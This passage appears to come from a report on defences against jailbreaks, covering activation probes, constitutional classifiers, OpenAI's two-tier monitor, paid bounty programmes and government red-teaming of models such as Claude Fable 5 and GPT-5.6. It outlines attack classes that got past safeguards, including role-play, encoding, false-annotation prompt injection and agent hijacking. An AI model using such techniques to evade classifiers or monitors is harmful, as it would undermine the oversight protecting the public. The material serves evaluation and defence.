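The other difficulty is that each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. For example, two conversations might begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph, because half of the examples containing it are labelled harmful. The probe should give that paragraph a low score.

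Anthropic's solution was to weight the tokens unequally in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = Σ<sub>t</sub> *v*<sub>t</sub> · BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*<sub>t</sub>)), where *v*<sub>t</sub> = e<sup>*z̄*<sub>t</sub>/τ</sup> / Σ<sub>s</sub> e<sup>*z̄*<sub>s</sub>/τ</sup>

Here *y* is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Anthropic used τ = 1, which gives a token with an average logit of 2 about 400 times the weight of a token with −4. In the conversation that turns to weapons, the harmless opening adds almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can score it as harmless. In a harmless conversation, any token with a high score dominates the loss, which is useful because one false alarm is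 enough to cut off an answer.

Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than the earlier cascade's low-compute classifier and almost as well as its high-compute one. The probe did considerably worse without averaging and weighting, each of which helped on its own. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

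### Why Anthropic combined the two detectors

The final system runs the probe on everything. If the probe raises an alarm, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 · *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 · *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

A combination like this helps only if its parts make different mistakes. Anthropic found that the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's scores less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. Pairing the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers, and used less compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly found that, for Google's models, probes effectively complemented text classifiers in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

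Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's answer more easily than its internal activations. This is plausible, but *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo causes a large change in the activations at the misspelt token, even though the model still largely understands what the user wants. The change fades over the next few tokens, so a probe that averages over 16 tokens is probably less affected than one that uses a single token. The work on Gemini describes unfamiliar kinds of input as a difficult problem for both probes and classifiers.

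### False positives at scale

Anthropic tested the final system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without affecting users. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%. At these rates, ten million harmless exchanges would lead to 5,000 wrongful refusals with the final system and 38,000 with the 2025 system.

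The comparison makes the improvement look larger than it probably was. The 0.38% comes from the sample of 5,000 conversations, where the rise was small enough to be chance. When Anthropic rebuilt the 2025 design for the newer study and measured it on production traffic, the refusal rate was only 0.073%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives these results for the four designs, and the last column applies each rate to ten million exchanges:

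| Design | Compute cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | Refusals in ten million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5,000 |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third between the 2025 design and the final one, though the final system refused slightly more than the two before it. The refusal rates come from different periods, so the smallest differences may reflect what users happened to ask. The cost of the classifiers fell much more. The old ones added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and the final ones cost 3.5% as much. They therefore add less than one percentage point, which fits Anthropic's own estimate of about 1%.

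### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage checks the topic of the content, while Anthropic's looks for harmful exchanges directly. OpenAI's 2025 *ChatGPT agent* system card describes a two-tiered monitor that covers all of the agent's traffic. According to OpenAI's later GPT-5 system card, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes, the first tier is "a fast, topical classifier model" that checks whether the content is related to biology. If it is, the content goes on to checks that need more compute.

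Recognising biology is easier than recognising an attack, so a small model can probably do it reliably. An attacker also gains nothing by sounding innocent if the subject is still obvious. But the second tier has to examine every biology question, including homework. A topic filter is also vulnerable to attacks that disguise the subject, as some of those on Anthropic's 2025 system did.

OpenAI sorts biological content into three levels. Biological weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as evading companies' checks on DNA orders. High-risk dual-use biology covers practical help with modifying or spreading a self-replicating organism, which could be used for vaccine research or for a weapon. General scientific explanations count as low risk. OpenAI also uses these categories to guide the model's refusal training and to find accounts for human review. It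 expects an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questions, which gives the company time to notice and ban the account.

The forum post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* says that OpenAI reported a score of 84% for the monitor on one test set, and 88% and 97% for the model's own training on two others. The 84% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 95%, because the companies used different attacks in different subjects and may have accepted different false positive rates.

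### Predicting how well a probe will work

A probe depends on the activations of one model, so a developer has to train a new one for each release. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, asked whether developers could predict how good the new probe would be. They trained probes, including a version of Anthropic's all-layer design, on 20 open models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples.

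They measured error as 1 − AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so an error of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 is perfect. With plenty of labels, the error followed a simple rule:

*E*(*N*) = *A* · *N*<sup>−α</sup>

Here *N* is the size of the monitored model in billions of parameters, and *A* and α are constants that Wu and Wei estimated from the data. On one task, distinguishing true statements from false ones, the error for the Qwen2.5 family fell from 0.18 with the smallest model to 0.056 with the largest, which had 72 billion parameters. Each doubling in size reduced the error by about 14%. This reduction ranged from 7% to 24% across families.

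With fewer labels the error is higher, and a second rule describes by how much:

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) · *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

*D* is the number of labels and *B* is another constant, about 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on this task. With no labels, the fraction equals 1 and the error is 0.5. As the number of labels grows, the fraction shrinks and the error approaches its minimum, and this happens faster for larger models. A 7-billion-parameter model has a minimum error of about 0.10. With 10,000 labels the fraction is about 0.11, so the predicted error is 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.11, or about 0.14.

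Wu and Wei fitted the rules to the smaller models in a family and used them to predict the error for the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. The rules also help with choosing a design. A simple probe that uses only the last token of the prompt does better with few labels, but Anthropic's design overtakes it as the number of labels grows. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the predicted crossover was at 9,300 labels and the measured one was at 9,100.

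These results are encouraging for defenders because the larger models that would be most useful to an attacker are also easier to monitor with a probe. However, AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, and a working system also needs a threshold for flagging them. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless updates to a model changed the false positive rate at an old threshold while AUROC barely moved. A developer who checked only AUROC would have missed most of these failures. The paper recommends estimating the false positive rate after each update with a trusted set of harmless prompts.

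### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

The 10,000 jailbreaks of 2025 and the 7,000 exchanges of 2026 are fixed test sets, so nobody adapted the attacks to the finished system. A real attacker can study each refusal and adjust the next attempt. In Anthropic's test, 4.4% of the jailbreaks succeeded, or about 440 prompts, and an attacker could have kept and developed any of them further.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a range of prompt injection defences. The researchers recorded the success rate of the strongest fixed attack on each defence, then let an automated attacker revise its injections after observing the results. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on the small open model Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on a Llama model. Some of the defences that scored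 best on fixed tests did badly against the adaptive attacker, which succeeded up to 50% of the time. The study tested prompt injection defences on small models, so its numbers don't apply to Anthropic's classifiers, but the reason for the gap applies to any defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that a defence tested only on static benchmarks should not be considered robust. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in recent commercial models, where static attacks almost never worked and adaptive ones worked more often. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that static attacks tend to plateau against the most robust systems, so a static test may hardly distinguish between them.

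A classifier's score also depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, on several kinds of malicious prompt. It detected 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks and 27.4% of indirect injections, so a test made up mostly of plain requests would give it an excellent score. Wu and Wei found that many public safety datasets were so easy that a probe scored almost perfectly after 32 examples. Harmful and harmless examples often differed in obvious vocabulary, so Wu and Wei wrote their own pairs that shared almost every word.

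Developers can also fit a system to its test without intending to. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset. For the 2026 comparison of detector pairs, Anthropic chose each pair's weights to minimise successful attacks in the test set itself. This probably made little difference for the probe and classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well, but the system would not have this small advantage against new attacks.

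Synthetic attacks may also be easier to catch because they can garble the model's answers, which makes the text look suspicious. Sharma and colleagues were surprised that their output classifier did better on held-out attacks than on familiar ones, and one of their explanations is that many of the held-out attacks damaged the answers in this way. A skilled attacker would look for a disguise that leaves the answer intact, and such a disguise would also reduce accuracy on GPQA the least. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of its classifiers to the public, and one team found a universal jailbreak within a week. *Constitutional Classifiers++* advises developers to keep using human red-teamers alongside automated tests, because a system developed using only synthetic benchmarks can fail on most cases outside them.

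## Paid red-team programmes and what they found

A person working for a prize can react to a refusal, unlike a fixed test set. Software companies use bug bounties to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them privately. Since 2024 Anthropic has run similar bounties on its safety classifiers, mostly through HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes. These bounties provide some of the most detailed public figures on how much human effort it takes to find a jailbreak.

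### How a jailbreak bounty works

The company gives every participant the same list of harmful target questions. Participants look for one technique that gets detailed answers to all of them, and the company pays more for a technique that works on more questions.

Anthropic pays most for universal jailbreaks because it is concerned about non-experts who want a model to supply the expertise for making a weapon. Sharma and colleagues argue that such a person would need help with most steps, would need specific details rather than textbook knowledge, and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. A technique that unblocks only one question in ten would therefore leave them without most of the help they need.

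Anthropic uses a rubric, as it does in its automated tests, to decide whether an answer is detailed enough. To write the rubric, a model lists the specific details in several helpful-only answers to the same question and keeps those that appear in most of them, leaving out safety advice, common laboratory techniques and words from the question. The rubric score of a participant's answer is the number of these details it contains.

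In most of Anthropic's bounties, an answer passes if it earns at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. If the rubric lists 12 details and that model typically supplies 10 of them, a participant needs five. The grader is a language model, so a participant could try a prompt injection on it. Its instructions are to ignore any request for a high score in an answer.

### The 2024 prototype

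Anthropic's first classifier bounty ran for two months and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus graded their applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-team contractors and some newcomers. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The ten target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

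Sharma and colleagues estimated the participants' hours from usage logs because nobody had timed them. They divided the logs into short intervals and counted an interval as work if the person sent at least one request in it. They chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the lower end of that range. Participants may have exaggerated their hours in the survey, which would make the whole estimate too high.

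Participants submitted 113 reports, and 85 remained after Anthropic removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. No report answered all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, but nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six even with all their reports combined. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question, and only four answered the hardest.

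Many of the passing answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Participants found it easier to satisfy the grader than to defeat the classifiers, and they often reworded a question until it sounded harmless or drew out very long answers that happened to contain many of the listed details. Sharma and colleagues give two example answers to a question about a toxin, which scored 5 and 8 out of 12, while an unguarded answer scored 10. The researchers judged the two answers less helpful than the unguarded one because both described general laboratory work without the context needed to make the toxin.

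One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a programming error in the software around the output classifier, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a jailbreak of the classifiers, although a real attacker would still have benefited from it.

The researchers used the best participant's result to estimate how much a partial jailbreak would help an attacker. They assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a dangerous process. The chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step process would then be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, and it assumes the steps are independent. A real attacker could retry a failed step or look for the missing detail elsewhere.

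The prototype's 44% refusal rate left attackers with few harmless-looking requests they could use to disguise harmful ones, but it also made the system useless as a product. The bounty cost Anthropic $95,000, including almost $3,000 for survey responses. It showed that a classifier could withstand thousands of hours of attack if its developer ignored false positives.

### The public challenge of February 2025

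Anthropic opened the improved classifiers, which refused far fewer harmless requests, to a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as eight levels. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. It offered no money until the third day, when it announced two prizes: $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

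Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that the team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's technique borderline because the technique needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last one. The other two entrants got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

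The successful entrants used methods already familiar from 2022 and 2023, including role-play, encoded text and prompt injection, but they needed many hours to find versions that worked.

Contest participants broke the system in fewer estimated hours than the prototype had withstood, most likely because Anthropic had made the newer system far more permissive to reduce refusals. Participants could also use an automated grader after every attempt, whereas the prototype's testers could resubmit a report only once. A real attacker would have neither option and would have to test an answer in a laboratory to find out whether it worked.

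The grader made some mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in ordinary use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers on what it found.

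### Four systems compared

Anthropic (2025) opened another invitation-only bounty in May 2025, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak against an unreleased version of its classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 22 May it moved the participants to the newly released Claude Opus 4. The results in *Constitutional Classifiers++* begin with the same two models, so they probably come at least partly from these programmes.

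The paper compares four classifier designs by their vulnerability discovery rate, the number of high-risk findings per thousand attempts. A finding is high-risk if one technique gets the model to answer at least six of eight target questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per thousand attempts | Reported discovery time |
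|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 27 hours on average for four that answered all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 100 hours for one that answered all eight |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 33 hours on average |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 30 hours |

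No participant found a technique that got the final design to answer all eight questions in even half as much detail as an unguarded model. The paper makes a weaker claim about the cascade, that no technique got it to answer all eight in about as much detail as an unguarded model.

According to a footnote, however, expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had made 569,000 attempts on the same system without finding one.

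The discovery times are hard to compare because participants reported their own times, and because a system with more findings is more likely to have a quick one. According to the paper, the final design had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. But it had only one finding, so its minimum is also its average. One of the two findings on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

### How strong the evidence of improvement is

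The discovery rate fell by almost three-quarters between the first design and the last, but the last rate is based on a single finding, so chance could account for much of the difference.

One way to check is to suppose that the final design was no better than the first. At the first design's rate, the expected number of findings in 198,000 attempts is

λ = 198,000 × 13 / 695,000 ≈ 3.7

If each attempt has the same small chance of success and the attempts are independent, the number of findings follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The probability of exactly *k* findings is

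P(*k*) = λ<sup>*k*</sup> e<sup>−λ</sup> / *k*!

By this calculation, an equally weak system would have produced no findings about 2.5% of the time and one finding about 9.1% of the time, or about 12% combined. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance. The calculation also treats the first design's rate as exact, although it comes from only 13 findings. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the figure to about 15%.

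The evidence for some improvement is stronger when the three newer designs are taken together. They had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If all four designs were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4% or 5% of the time. The figures provide almost no evidence that the final design is more robust than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 findings on average, and would yield one or none 48% of the time. The final design's clear advantage over the cascade is that it uses much less compute.

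These percentages all assume independent attempts, which is unrealistic. A participant may send thousands of variations on one idea, and a person who finds one jailbreak is more likely to find another. Findings therefore cluster, which makes unusually high and low counts more common. The true chance that an equally weak system would produce a result this good is therefore probably above 12%.

The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a participant who switched from careful manual work to a script could send ten times as many requests and lower the discovery rate without the system being any harder to break. The final design received 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute. The count includes only requests from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for something else.

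The programmes also differed in the model being guarded and in their rules. Anthropic thinks the change of model matters little, because its earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Before testing the cascade, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on, and raised the maximum payment to $35,000. Practice material and higher prizes should lead to more findings. But Anthropic also paid less for techniques that answered only some of the questions, so a participant with a six-question jailbreak, which would have counted as high-risk, had less reason to report it. It is therefore unclear whether the new rules made the later designs look stronger or weaker. The fairest comparison is between the cascade and the final design, which were tested under similar rules, but the difference between them is also the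 easiest to explain by chance.

### Bounties around Claude Fable 5

By March 2026 the weapons bounty had become permanent. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants can report jailbreaks at any time and receive up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The target questions are about biology. Participants get free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with its current classifiers, so they attack the system the public uses rather than a prototype.

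Anthropic ran a separate bounty on cyberattacks before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes the company's claim that this bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, most of that testing was not on Fable 5.

The bounty, run with Gray Swan, had a public and a private part. In the public part, participants attacked the older Claude Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, with the same classifier but a different probe. They made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. In the private part, participants who had passed Anthropic's checks attacked Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000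 submissions succeeded. Anthropic then continued the private part as hourly paid work, partly to keep people interested in such a difficult task.

These participants had to get the model to complete tasks such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware, rather than answer questions scored against a rubric. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked rather than that the model lacked the ability. Participants could write their own system prompt and use other AI models to help, as long as the model under test did the essential reasoning.

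Anthropic lists several limits on these results. Participants worked through a web arena without direct programming access, which ruled out highly automated attacks. They also could not rewind a conversation after a block and try a different continuation. The checks on participants and the short schedule reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5.

Even without these limits, 100,000 attempts with no universal jailbreak would leave a lot of uncertainty. The chance of finding none is e<sup>−λ</sup>, where λ is the expected number of findings, so a system with one universal jailbreak per 33,000 attempts on average would still have a 5% chance of showing none in 100,000. In 695,000 attempts against Anthropic's oldest design in the table, testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to every question. At that rate, there would have been a 56% chance of finding none in 100,000 attempts. Cyber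 tasks and weapons questions are too different to use this figure to estimate Fable 5's robustness, but a system with known universal jailbreaks could easily have produced the same result.

Reports of bypasses followed soon after the release on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a method from Amazon researchers that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government knew of the report by 12 June. The finding does not necessarily contradict the bounty result, because identifying some vulnerabilities is much narrower than unblocking most cyber tasks. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* claims eleven earlier jailbreaks, but 0DIN runs its own bounty programme and has a commercial interest in a high count.

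Anthropic later opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in that model. The statement does not cover less severe jailbreaks. Prompt injection now has paid testing too, including a live bug bounty that Anthropic has run across several kinds of agent.

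### What an unclaimed prize shows

If Anthropic had closed the February 2025 challenge after five days instead of seven, it would have had no winner, but the classifiers would have been just as vulnerable. A bounty without a winner shows that a particular group, working under particular rules, did not report a jailbreak in the time they had. This is useful evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes, especially when the group is large and the attempts are well documented, but it cannot establish that no universal jailbreak exists.

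Pay affects who takes part and how long they persist. Anthropic paid a total of about $20 per estimated hour of work on the prototype and $15 on the public challenge. Most participants earned nothing, so a professional with other work might well have stayed away or stopped early. This may help explain why outside experts broke the cascade when bounty participants had not. In 2024 an answer earned the full reward if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had no financial reason to go further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

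In other respects, a bounty makes the attacker's job easier than it would be in real life. Anthropic told the prototype's testers how the system worked and which of their answers had passed. It did not ban them for setting off the classifiers hundreds of times, though it might ban a customer who did the same. An attacker outside the programme has to avoid detection and judge the answers alone. However, that attacker has no deadline and can combine several narrow jailbreaks that would each earn little in a bounty.

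Outsiders can rarely check the results. Members of the permanent programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and may reveal only that it exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to publish a jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. This keeps effective attacks from people who would misuse them, but it also means that almost all public information about these bounties comes from the company whose product they test. Anthropic has published results that count against its own systems, including the universal jailbreak of February 2025 and the footnote about the cascade, which makes its other reports more credible. It has not published the attempts themselves, so outsiders cannot recount them or check how many came from the same few people.

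## How expert red teams work and how long they need

Anthropic's bounties bring in a wide variety of attacks from a large pool of people. To find weaknesses that take deeper technical knowledge, the company also works with specialist teams, two of them from governments. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced AI systems, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a similar role. Both work with developers under voluntary agreements. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says these tests are meant to help governments learn more about the risks of AI and help developers learn where their systems are weak.

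FAR.AI does similar work from outside government. According to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, its red-teaming of GPT-5 and a benchmark it disclosed to developers led OpenAI and Google to make fixes to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. FAR.AI adds that many of the problems it finds still have no technical solution.

### How a joint test works

Testers need an agreed definition of harm. UK AISI judged OpenAI's biology safeguards by OpenAI's own policy on biological misuse, and Anthropic gave government testers a list of specific forbidden requests and its criteria for grading answers. Using the company's definition keeps testers from spending time on material the company allows, but it also makes them less likely to report dangerous material that the policy permits.

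The testers then get access that no customer has. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), from May 2025 UK AISI received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that UK AISI could test others separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which testers could also see the classifiers' scores. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model first, then adapt it as they added safeguards.

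As in Anthropic's bounties, testers can also grade answers against those of the unprotected model. UK AISI's team for the OpenAI tests combined specialists in attacking AI systems with biosecurity specialists. A red-teamer with no training in biology could easily mistake a fluent but wrong answer for a successful jailbreak.

Expert red teams work in rounds. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. UK AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities in detail. OpenAI responded to some by retraining its classifiers and to others by changing the product or how it enforced its rules. Several of the flaws were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation, so testing the classifier alone would not have found them.

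Anthropic's testers found that prompt injection using false annotations, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the text, could get text completely past early versions of its classifiers. Even classifiers trained for the task shared this weakness with Marco Buono's 2022 checker. Anthropic has since patched its classifiers against this attack.

Patching one attack at a time may not be enough. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to counter the whole class of attack. Anthropic doesn't name the new structure, but the exchange classifier it described four months later addresses the same kind of weakness.

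After a repair, the developer tries the attack again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, describes regression testing, in which the company reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they still fail. Regression tests cannot rule out new variations on old attacks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate every jailbreak that UK AISI had reported in GPT-5.6, the previous model family, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

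Testers report their findings privately, and the public usually gets a short summary after the developer fixes the problem. Researchers who have no arrangement with the developer may have nowhere to send a finding, and AI Frontiers argues that they need effective reporting channels too.

### Early and expert attacks side by side

The table compares the best-known injections of 2022 and 2023 with the work of expert teams in 2025 and 2026.

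| | Early prompt injection | Expert red-teaming of classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Make an application follow a stranger's instructions, often with a harmless result | Get help with weapons or cyberattacks that the developer tries to block |
| Layer attacked | The application's prompt | Refusal training, classifiers and probes together |
| Feedback used | The application's reply | The reply, plus classifier scores or labels and sometimes the monitor's reasoning |
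| Time and staff | One person, sometimes on the first attempt | AI and subject specialists, who may need hours for one jailbreak and work for months in all |
| Breadth of success | Usually one application or one task | One technique that works on many forbidden requests |
| Proof of harm | A screenshot of the reply | Grading against a rubric or an unguarded model, or a test of whether the model can still complete hacking tasks |
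| What happens to the finding | The attacker posts it, and the developer may block that wording | The team reports it privately, and the developer repairs the system and tests it again |

Much of the contrast comes from the two groups' different goals, shown in the first row. A fairer comparison for the 2022 prompt injections is CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and operate websites for its user.

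In 2025 CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in this product. They looked useless at first because other protections blocked them. CAISI got around those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, and the complete attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

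CAISI needed experts in both cybersecurity and AI, and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. Its attack was much harder to build than Riley Goodside's one-sentence prompt injection, but could have done far more damage.

### How long a jailbreak takes

UK AISI's early jailbreak tests provide a baseline. In May 2024 the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published results for four widely used models, which it did not name. It used questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and from its own set, and graded the responses with both an automated grader and human experts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that the models complied in 90% to 100% of cases when the researchers tried the same basic attacks five times in a row.

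A success rate near 100% leaves little room to compare one model with another. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, instead compares models by how long his team took to find a universal jailbreak:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models that came out six months apart, on biology | About 10 minutes for the older model | Over 7 hours for the newer one | At least 42 |
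| One model, on different subjects | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biology | 30 |
| Recent models from different developers, on biology | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | 10 |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes the comparison of the older and newer models and reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also reports that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Open-weight models are even weaker because users can cheaply remove the refusal training and turn off any classifier, and the developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. A summary of Davies's talk gives a ratio of 15 between closed and open-weight models.

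The time experts needed to find jailbreaks did not rise steadily in 2026 tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared to preserve its performance on public hacking benchmarks, unlike the disguises that lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions. UK AISI had help that outsiders would lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback from the classifiers.

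### Why the classifier has become the hard part

The thirtyfold gap between subjects on a single model suggests that refusals were not the main obstacle. If they were, the other subjects should have taken much longer than ten minutes, because developers train a model to refuse many kinds of harmful request. Developers may build a monitoring model for only one subject, however, and biology is among the most heavily defended.

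Tests of refusals without the other safeguards support the same conclusion. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in its family, refused only 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. The other 41% would have reached the classifiers.

Role-play and other tricks that exploit the main model's competing objectives are less likely to work on a classifier, which doesn't take part in the conversation. The attacker has to make a request clear enough for the main model to answer but obscure enough for the classifier to miss. The answer also has to get past the classifier while staying clear enough for the attacker to use.

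If GPT-5.6 Sol's probes indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue. All conversations also pass through OpenAI's two-stage monitor, which covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. A disguise that gets a harmful request past the main model may not work on the probes or the monitor.

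OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs. The benefit can be large. Its cyber monitoring system caught 80.6% of the harmful examples in a deliberately difficult test, so it missed 19.4%. Suppose that the model gives in to 41% of attacks and the monitor misses 19.4% of them. If the failures are independent, the share of attacks that beat both layers is

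0.41 × 0.194 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

If every attack that the monitor missed also beat the model, the share would be 19.4% rather than 8%. The two error rates come from different test sets, so the 8% is only an illustration. Attackers also look for inputs that beat both layers at once, which would push the real figure up.

The main model may become a harder target again. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with new techniques, and it refused 91.5% of requests in the same kind of cyber test, so the share that got past the main model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. These are OpenAI's own tests, and an expert who can adapt to Astra may get more than 8.5% of requests through.

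### Investment or capability

Davies thinks that progress so far has come mainly from companies' targeted work, such as separate classifiers and special training against jailbreaks. People once hoped that smarter models would recognise a harmful request however the user disguised it, but he thinks this has contributed less.

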